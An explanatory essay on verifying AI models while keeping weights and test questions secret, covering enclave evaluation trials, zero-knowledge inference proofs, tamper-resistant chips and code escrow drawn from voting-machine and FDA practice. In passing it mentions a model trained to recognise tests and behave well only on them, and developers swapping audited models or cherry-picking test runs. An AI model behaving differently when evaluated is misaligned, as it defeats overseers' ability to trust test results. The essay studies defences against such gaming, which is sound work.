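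For an AI evaluation, the developer has to supply the code that runs the model, and that code may itself be a trade secret. The evaluator may also want to keep its scoring code secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on a list both sides have accepted. The list can include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The evaluator then doesn't know the order in which the hidden code does its multiplications, which may be the valuable part, but does know that the code cannot send the test questions out.

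One party rents the machine and can switch the enclave off, but has no other privilege. The parties can swap fake versions of the model and the test so that each can write code that works with the other's. Then they upload the real ones and review and approve the code. The enclave runs it and releases the results to the agreed recipients.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the open-source program PySyft for this kind of work, first tried it on GPU enclaves with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions.

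The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving the code, for a test of five questions that did not need to be kept secret.

On 27 August 2026, Google announced a trial with real secrets, using its small closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The first evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. It used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test maintained by the industry body MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

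Google sent the weights into an enclave on its own cloud, where an Intel processor with encrypted memory controlled an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to run AI models. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then separately tested the same model with private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

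| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | Britain's AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, closed |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Unused AILuminate prompts, then Singapore's own private prompts |
| Graphics chip | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H100 |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |

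Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the arrangement to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam. Trask and colleagues describe the setup but give no scores for either test, so the trials show that the parties could agree to run an evaluation this way, but not how safe the model is. Google also risked little. It was by then sharing models from its 3.5 series with American officials, so a leak of Flash Lite's weights would have harmed it far less than a leak of its newest models' weights.

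### Where the 2026 trial fell short

Trask and colleagues admit several departures from their design. Gemini's code relies on Google's proprietary functions, and rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confine it to the permitted list. Google told this to AVERI, which accepted it.

Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source code is open, and outside parties have checked the process that builds it. But each build includes Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report.

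These gaps matter more in combination. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat the user. In this trial Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, and it also wrote the code that nobody could inspect, built the operating system and vouched for the attestation. AVERI was trying to keep its questions from Google, but its protection depended largely on Google's good behaviour. The enclave was still safer than Google's public service, because Google could have read the questions only by deliberately subverting its own security product, and accidental leaks are probably more common than deliberate ones. But the protection was much weaker than the word "cryptographic" suggests.

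The 2024 rehearsal was better in this one respect, because it ran in the cloud of Microsoft, which was neither the developer nor the evaluator. A developer that trusts enclaves enough to recommend them to evaluators should be willing to put its weights in one on someone else's premises.

Trask and colleagues found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle, citing Nvidia's figure that enclaves require less than 5 per cent extra computing. The effort went into legal agreements and code review. A certifier could cut much of this work by approving one standard contract and one standard program for all developers, which lawyers and engineers would have to agree on only once.

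### What a clean result leaves open

An attestation does not show whether the test was any good. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes the same point about public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The hardware can show which model and scoring rules processed an application, but not that the score was fair.

The 2026 trial ran black-box tests inside an enclave, with all the weaknesses of such tests. Enclaves could support much deeper tests. An evaluator could send in code that examines the model's internal activity or searches for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and get back only the findings. But both sides approve the code beforehand, and good investigators change their plans when they find something unexpected. If each change needed another half-hour of review, few evaluators would follow up a hunch.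 The parties could approve a flexible tool once, but a tool flexible enough to be useful could also extract more of the developer's secrets.

Even when the test questions are secret, a company can test several versions of a model and choose the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions took a secret test and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would on average be about two points above that version's true level. Evaluators should therefore publish how many versions they tested.

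A developer might also train a model to recognise tests in general, so that it behaves well on any of them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe making evaluations robust against this as a very difficult open problem.

Users of an enclave also have to trust the chip maker. If Intel or AMD lost control of the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could sign a false attestation that looked genuine. A government that distrusts American chip companies might not accept their signatures even if the cryptography is sound.

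In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the computer. According to SecurityWeek, it can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and use them to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. Chip makers do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks, and the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes the new findings as confirming that position. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that resisting an attacker with physical access is the purpose of an enclave.

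For AI evaluation, Schneier's objection is stronger, because the evaluator wants an enclave precisely when it doesn't trust the machine's owner. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up some resistance to physical attack so that enclaves could run large workloads quickly, and concludes that users must trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. Both points favour running the enclave on a host that belongs to neither party.

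The American testing framework has the same two-sided problem, and it is acute because the National Security Agency's benchmarks are classified and the developers' weights are closed. An enclave could let officials run their benchmarks without holding a readable copy of the weights. But an intelligence agency would surely insist on keeping the machine in its own building, so the developer would bear the risk of a physical attack by people unusually skilled at such attacks.

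### Attesting the service that customers use

Even a perfect test establishes something only about the model tested. Aguirre and Millet (2024) warn in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a provider could pass an audit with one model and deploy another, and that users could not tell. Bucknall and colleagues think developers have a commercial reason to do this, since the version that does best on safety tests may not be the one customers like most. As a first step, they suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

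A label helps prevent accidental mix-ups, but a company could deliberately put the same label on two models. Attestation would be harder to fake. The enclave used for the evaluation would compute a hash of the weights, the filters and the system prompt, and the certifier would publish the hash with its verdict. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. The developer would serve its customers from enclaves too, and each customer's software would check that the attested hash matched the certified one before sending a request. If the developer changed a filter, the hashes would no longer match, and the certificate would not cover the new version, even if nobody had noticed the change.

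Companies already run some AI services in enclaves, mainly to protect users' data from the operator. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt. In June 2026, Google Cloud announced that it had worked with Apple to build a platform for Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Bicakci proposes that the enclave also sign a record of each decision, linking the applicant's document, the model, the scoring rules and the output. An applicant who appealed could then prove which version had judged the application.

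The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an outside review of WhatsApp's enclave service for AI features. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurements, so an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have changed what the software did without changing the attestation. A certified developer might be tempted to leave its frequently changed filters out of the measurement for convenience, and a certifier should not allow this.

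The 2026 trial used one chip, but large models run on many connected chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters next. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might leak information about the model. Developers also constantly test variations of their models on some customers, and they would have to get each variation certified or serve it without a certificate. They would dislike this, but a certifier would learn a good deal from the number of variations.

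Aguirre and Millet's 2024 proof of concept covered an earlier step, training. It used a security chip found in most servers to tie a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. It worked only for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it. If somebody extended it to full training runs, a certifier could check a developer's claim about the training data without keeping the data.

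### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. For an AI model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that fixes them without disclosing them. The developer then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produced that output from the given prompt. The person checking the proof does not need to see the weights or trust Intel.

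The proof system turns the model's calculation into an enormous set of equations and checks them at random points, which would almost certainly reveal a false step. This takes a lot of computation. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkGPT, which took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (word fragments) that the model had generated in about a tenth of a second, or roughly 1,560 times as long. zkGPT also handles only models about the size of GPT-2.

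Costs had fallen a long way by November 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a single graphics chip. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Across his tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works on a much larger model.

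| System | Model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | About the size of GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens, on a 192-core computer | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one graphics chip | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window, on one graphics chip, in batches of 24 | Yes |

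The figures aren't directly comparable, because by default a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the window, while Sable checks every token of a reply and the rule for when the reply ends. Solberg says that a reply somebody had cut short would pass FlashProve's check. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and he estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely, so Sable as built suits open models. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, keeps the weights hidden however many proofs the developer issues, but it needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 13 terabytes, which a large developer could easily store.

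Proofs also require exact arithmetic. Ordinary AI chips round results in ways that vary with the machine and the workload, so Solberg converted the model to whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. The converted model's preferred next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. On two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, converted versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. A certificate based on such proofs would apply to the converted model, so the developer would have to sell that version.

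*Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rated these proofs as still requiring research and found that none of four major vendors offered them. That remains a fair judgement for proving every reply to every customer, since a billion requests of 4,096 tokens a day would cost $64 million a day at Sable's price. But a certifier could check a random sample instead, as in election audits. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for one request in a hundred, a check of 300 random requests would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, for about $19 at the same price. The provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the certifier had picked. A hiding proof for a closed model might cost more than Sable's, but the cost of the check could rise a thousandfold and still be trivial for a frontier developer.

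Proofs of this kind don't keep the evaluator's questions secret, because the developer has to run the model on them to make the proof. Bucknall and colleagues point out that published schemes for zero-knowledge audits assume that the developer sees the whole audit. Enclaves and proofs would therefore work best together. An evaluator could run its secret questions in an enclave, and random proofs could later confirm that customers were getting the same weights. Both methods would still need an evaluator who knows what to ask.

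### Hardware built for inspection

Petrie and colleagues propose chips designed from the start to support checks like these. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that has access to all the data going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also permanently disable the chip. This would protect against the physical attacks of 2025 much better than a guarded building does. The design would be fully open source so that rival governments could each inspect it.

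Besides signing statements, the guarantee processor could report that a training run had stayed below an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact figure. It could also release a model's weights only to other approved devices with particular safeguards, or require regular tests during training and stop the run if the model scored too high. It would need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if the owner failed to install them. The danger is that whoever controls the updates could switch off a country's AI, so Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states share that control.

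Nobody has built the full device. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list such devices among six largely independent ways to check what a large data centre is doing. Others include security features inside the chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think people will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that even a perfectly verified rule can fail to achieve its purpose. For example, a regulator could be certain that a model scored below a limit but wrong about whether the limit made anyone safer.

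A national certifier doesn't need most of this. Special chips would mainly help states that have no inspector they all trust, whereas a regulator with legal powers can send people into the building. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest measures to introduce because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a company or state whose staff were loyal. An employee can also report that managers arranged the test so that the model would pass, which hardware would struggle to detect.

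## Escrow: depositing code or model weights with a third party

An evaluator can test a model in an enclave only while the developer still has the model and agrees to load it. A developer can refuse, go bankrupt or delete an old version. Escrow guards against this because a third party holds a copy of the code or weights, and may release it or let someone examine it only under agreed conditions.

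### How software escrow works

Companies use escrow because the makers of software they depend on may go out of business. The maker (the depositor), the customer (the beneficiary) and an escrow agent, who keeps the deposit, all sign the agreement. The customer cannot see the deposit until an event triggers its release. *What is software escrow*, a guide by Escode, which sells the service, gives the maker's insolvency as an example of such an event.

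Somebody has to check that the deposit is usable. Source code may not build without the right compiler, libraries and settings, as the engineers in Banbury found with Huawei's code. A careful agent confirms that every listed item is there, builds the program on a clean computer from the deposit alone, and runs it. This shows that the deposit contains a working program. To learn whether it is the program the customer uses, the agent also has to compare the two binaries, and do so again after every update.

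Escrow preserves a copy of the code as evidence. The vendor can't later alter or destroy that copy, and the certifier can inspect it when a question comes up. Escrow by itself doesn't verify the code, because the agent stores whatever the vendor deposits, including any faults or hidden commands.

### North Carolina and the Windows problem

In a 2004 election, North Carolina lost more than 4,000 votes because voting machines accepted more ballots than their memory could hold, according to eWeek's *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*. In August 2005 the legislature passed a law requiring every vendor to deposit its software with an independent agent approved by the state elections board. A court brief by the digital rights group EFF quoted the list of required items, which included the source code, executable program, build scripts, libraries and complete documentation, roughly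 what an engineer needs to rebuild the program.

North Carolina's *GS 163-165.9A* also requires a list of the programmers and a sworn statement by the vendor's chief executive that the deposit matches the software in its voting systems. The statement is weak evidence that the deposited code compiles to the software on the machines, but it gives one named person a strong reason to ask the engineers. *GS 163-165.7* requires the escrow agent to give the source code to the county that bought the machines if the vendor faces bankruptcy proceedings or fails to repair or update the software as agreed.

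Diebold objected that the law covered "all software that is relevant to functionality, setup, configuration, and operation". Its machines ran on Microsoft Windows, and it had neither the Windows source code nor the names of the people who wrote it. A wilful breach was a felony, and the board could also impose a penalty of $100,000. The board told bidders to deposit whatever was "available" and explain the rest, but the word "available" was not in the statute. On 4 November Diebold sued, won temporary protection from prosecution, and submitted its bid.

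The dispute in *Diebold Election Systems, Inc. v. The North Carolina State Board of Elections* (2005) was narrow. According to the transcript of the next hearing, in Wake County Superior Court, Diebold's lawyer, Douglas Hanna, told the judge that the company had already put all of its own code in escrow, with North Carolina as beneficiary. Judge Narley Cashwell refused to extend the protection because nobody had yet accused Diebold of breaking the law. "I don't think we have an issue here yet," he said, according to a news report reposted by VotersUnite.

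That same week, the board certified Diebold anyway, along with ES&S. EFF then sued over the state's process. A Diebold spokesman, quoted in Computerwoche's *EFF files suit over e-voting in N.C*, said the state had determined that none of the vendors could comply. Diebold soon withdrew from the state's purchasing process, EFF announced.

Diebold's objection to the drafting was fair, because a law that no vendor can obey leaves officials to decide which breaches to overlook. But exempting everything a vendor did not write would also have been a mistake, since all twelve serious flaws that Mojave Research found in Puerto Rico's machines were in off-the-shelf software. The legislature could have required vendors to deposit their own source code and, for other companies' components, the exact binaries and version numbers. An inspector could then at least look up the known flaws in each version.

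The same difficulty would arise with an AI model, because its developer usually runs it with other companies' software and chips.

### Wisconsin and Jill Stein's reviewers

Wisconsin also keeps voting software in escrow, but it gives candidates a right to look at it. The statute published by the Wisconsin Legislature requires vendors to deposit the relevant software within 90 days of a system's approval and within 10 days of any change. Each party to a recount may name people to examine the software that counted the votes. Those people must first agree in writing to take the highest degree of reasonable care to keep proprietary information confidential.

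Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate for president in 2016, obtained a recount in Wisconsin and asked for this access on 6 December 2016. The recount gave Donald Trump a net gain of 131 votes out of almost three million. Local officials had counted about 58 per cent of the ballots by hand, so there was good evidence that the machines had not changed the result. But the statute does not require a candidate to show a reason for suspicion, as the Florida judge had required Christine Jennings to do.

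Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Final Commission Decision*, of March 2018, shows how much a right of access depends on its terms. Pro V & V, one of the accredited laboratories that test voting systems, obtained the escrowed code and picked out the parts that it believed recorded and tallied votes. Stein's reviewers would see only those parts. The two sides then proposed very different reviews, and the commission settled on something in between:

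| | Stein's first plan | The vendors' plan | The commission's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Yes | No | Yes, on screen and read-only |
| Automated tools that scan the code | Yes | No | Yes, if approved beforehand |
| Trying to break the security | Yes | No | No |
| Running test ballots | As part of the security tests | Yes | Yes, with ballots marked by Stein's team |
| Effort | 145 person-weeks | Not the main dispute | 36 person-weeks: 12 people for 3 weeks |

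The commission reasoned that the law concerned accuracy, and that a hypothetical security flaw was irrelevant to whether the machines had counted correctly in November 2016. That reading is defensible, but it makes the review much less useful against sabotage. Suppose somebody had hidden code in the module that sets the machine's clock, and that code switched a few votes only on election day. A laboratory looking for code that tallies votes might leave that module out, and a hundred test ballots run in April would all be counted correctly.

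The reviewers would also have seen only the deposit, which might differ from what the machines ran. The statute requires the commission to adopt a procedure for checking that the two match. The Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Approval of Electronic Voting Equipment* (2024), a chapter of rules that dates largely from 2000, requires a deposit but contains no such procedure. In WisPolitics' *Peckarsky campaign* (2021), Peter Peckarsky, then campaigning for the Senate, alleged that the commission had never held the components itself and had been unable to match some of them to the machines.

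ES&S and Dominion sued in April 2018 to have the confidentiality agreement forbid Stein's team to publish any conclusions or criticism. They argued that an opinion formed by reading secret code uses the secret. Judge Stephen Ehlke ruled against them that December. Associated Press' *Review of Wisconsin voting machines could be made public* quotes his view that such an opinion "is not by itself proprietary information". Under the ruling, reviewers could announce that the software worked, or that outsiders could interfere with the count, as long as they kept the code confidential.

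ES&S appealed and lost in April 2020. According to Hamilton Consulting, the appeals court held that the statute protects the software components, and that publishing an opinion about them is not an unauthorised use of trade secrets. The state's Supreme Court declined to take the case. Schwab reported in the Green Party's newspaper (*Stein Recount Scores Legal Wins*) that Stein was then discussing an inspection with Alex Halderman, who had studied Georgia's machines. No public account shows that the inspection took place.

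The ruling is useful to any certifier because it separates conclusions about the software from its confidential details. Some opinions will be hard to classify. "The scanner miscounts when a precinct has more than 32,767 ballots" is an opinion about accuracy, but a programmer could also infer from it something about how the code stores numbers. Stein had an explicit statutory right and won in court twice, yet nearly four years after the election her experts still had not seen the code. A deposit can preserve evidence through such a delay, but an election result or an AI model's release can't wait that long.

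### Secrets a supplier gives only to the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts deposits of trade secrets and holds them itself. Suppose a company wants approval for a heart pump with a special coating, but the coating's manufacturer will not reveal the recipe, even to the pump company. The manufacturer can send the recipe to the FDA in a master file. US federal regulations (eCFR) define a master file as a reference source that may contain details of a facility, process, methodology or component used in making a medical device.

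The manufacturer then writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file for the pump. According to the FDA's *Master Files*, the letter goes into the pump company's application and names the file and the product it covers. The manufacturer can add further restrictions. FDA reviewers can read the recipe alongside the application, but the pump company never sees the recipe.

Unlike ordinary escrow, a master file lets the agency read the material as soon as an application refers to it, without a bankruptcy or a lawsuit. It also suits a problem that AI is making common. A company that builds a diagnostic device on a closed model can't describe how the developer trained the model, because it doesn't know. The developer could put its training records and test results in a master file and authorise the agency to use them for that device. The device maker still couldn't fully explain what it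 was selling, and the arrangement would fail if the developer updated the model without telling both the device maker and the agency.

### What a model deposit would have to contain

Escrow companies already offer to store AI models for business customers. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* warns that an agreement has to cover assets that ordinary contracts leave out, such as weights, training data and prompt libraries. The company tests deposits by rebuilding the system in isolation, according to its *AI Escrow*. These services are meant for businesses that want to keep operating if a supplier fails. A certifier would instead want to find out why a model did something harmful, or whether its developer had told the truth about it.

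Weights alone would not be enough to answer either question. Nobody can run them without code that loads them, arranges the calculations in the right order and spreads the work across many chips. Some of that code may be proprietary and tied to the developer's own systems, as Google's was in the 2026 enclave trial. An escrow agent would also need enough hardware. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least ten H100s just to load the model.

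Even a deposited model that runs may not behave as it did for customers, because its output also depends on other components. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed changes to a model's output, lists the serving code, the settings for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, and any rules that adjust or filter the output. It proposes recording a time-stamped fingerprint of each. A deposit made for investigating accidents would need all of these components, plus the system prompt and the separate models that many developers use as filters. Training records would help with a different question, such as whether the developer had trained the model on a certifier's test.

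Storage is a small part of the cost of escrow. *Proof of retention*, an online essay about preserving retired models, estimates that keeping everything needed to run one costs about $10,000 over thirty years, including spare copies.

### The risk of a second copy

The main objection to depositing weights is theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers promise to protect the weights of more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. An outside agent would have to match that protection or become the easier target. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent annual chance of losing its weights, and a less well-defended agent has a 3 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that somebody steals the model is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or nearly 4 per cent, about four times the developer's risk alone. An agent that held several developers' models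 would also attract more effort from thieves, a concern the Congressional Research Service has raised about federal testing systems.

These figures are invented, and the real difference might be the reverse. A developer has to keep its weights on machines that serve customers all day, while an escrow agent could keep an encrypted copy on offline disks in a vault. The copy would be most exposed when someone took it out to use it.

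Two lighter arrangements reduce the risk:

| What the third party holds | What a thief would get there | Could a certifier test the model if the developer refused to help? |
|---|---|---|
| A full, readable copy | A working model | Yes, with enough chips |
| An encrypted copy, with the key split among several holders | An unreadable file | Yes, if enough holders agreed |
| A fingerprint only | Nothing useful | No |

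### Depositing only a fingerprint

A developer could keep the weights and register only a hash of them. If the model caused an accident, investigators could demand the weights and compute their hash. The developer couldn't substitute a safer model, because its hash would not match.

*Proof of retention* would go further by having the developer regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds the registered file, which anyone could check without learning what the file contains. One way to build such a scheme is to divide the file into blocks and have the developer answer questions about randomly chosen ones. If the developer had deleted one block in a hundred, 460 random questions would have a 99 per cent chance of hitting a missing block. The essay calls the method "strictly safer than escrow" because it creates no new copies. The essay's aim is to let future models trust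 that developers keep their promises to preserve old ones. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for at least the company's lifetime, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

By the essay's own account, a developer could register a file of zeros and keep it as promised. An independent check is needed to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model, and the enclave that runs an evaluation could do it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes matching the hash at training, evaluation and deployment, and estimates that this could be ready in one to four years. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe an enclave-based system that lets several regulators check a model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

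*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on checking companies that fine-tune models for clients, proposes that the provider publish the base model's hash before signing any contract, when it can't yet prepare a doctored version for a particular client. By the same logic, a developer should register each version before releasing it and before anybody asks about it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a published hash to hold a provider to the model it claims to serve. The provider also logs some of the model's internal results for each answer, so that an auditor can later check a random selection.

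A developer may need to register many hashes, because companies often compress weights to run them more cheaply, which changes the file and may slightly change the model's behaviour. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the body that writes internet standards, proposes separate signatures for the full-precision and compressed weights. When two hashes differ, an investigator can't tell from them whether the developer changed one number or replaced the whole model.

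A certifier that keeps only a cryptographic hash of the software depends on the developer surviving and cooperating. If the developer goes bankrupt and someone wipes its servers, the certifier will have no copy of the software to check against the hash.

### Splitting the key

An encrypted copy protects against that loss. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the file to an agent, then divides the key among several holders so that none of them can open the file alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a step at random, say 17, and gives the holders 42 + 17 = 59, 42 + 2 × 17 = 76 and 42 + 3 × 17 = 93. The first two holders can subtract 59 from 76 to get 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. The first holder alone can't tell whether the key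 is 42 with a step of 17, or 30 with a step of 29. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that keeps a single share from revealing anything about the key.

If the developer, the regulator and a neutral body each held a share, the regulator and the neutral body could together open the deposit over the developer's objection, but neither could do so alone. The neutral body would in effect decide whether the release conditions had been met, so the agreement would need to state them precisely. They might include a serious accident, a court order or the developer's insolvency.

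*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) considers who should hold a different secret, the identities of the people behind AI agents in China. It accepts that splitting a secret among several holders resists abuse better than leaving it with the state, and concludes that a state should not hold any such deposit unless courts can be shown to constrain that state. Developers would surely apply the same test to model weights, because the US government has kept its testing rules secret.

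Splitting the key no longer protects the model once the holders combine their shares, because whoever decrypts the file then has a working copy. The holders could agree to release their shares only to an enclave running an approved test. The enclave that first evaluated the model could also encrypt it for deposit in the same session, which would prevent the developer from depositing the wrong file. No one is known to have tried this with a frontier model.

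### Nobody requires it yet

No government is known to have made a frontier developer deposit its weights with a third party. The closest arrangement is the American testing framework, but there the inspector is also the custodian, and only during a voluntary review. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order behind the framework as reinforcing the state's claim to "see" and assess a model, whereas escrow would also require someone to keep it.

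Compulsory deposit would face resistance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares AI laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice passed. The USMCA could also be an obstacle to requiring foreign companies to deposit source code.

A law requiring developers to register a fingerprint of every released version, and to keep the matching files for some years, would be much easier to pass than mandatory escrow. It would create no second copy and cost little. It would also make existing powers more useful, because the European Commission can demand a model's weights, but a developer can't supply them if it has deleted the version that caused the harm.
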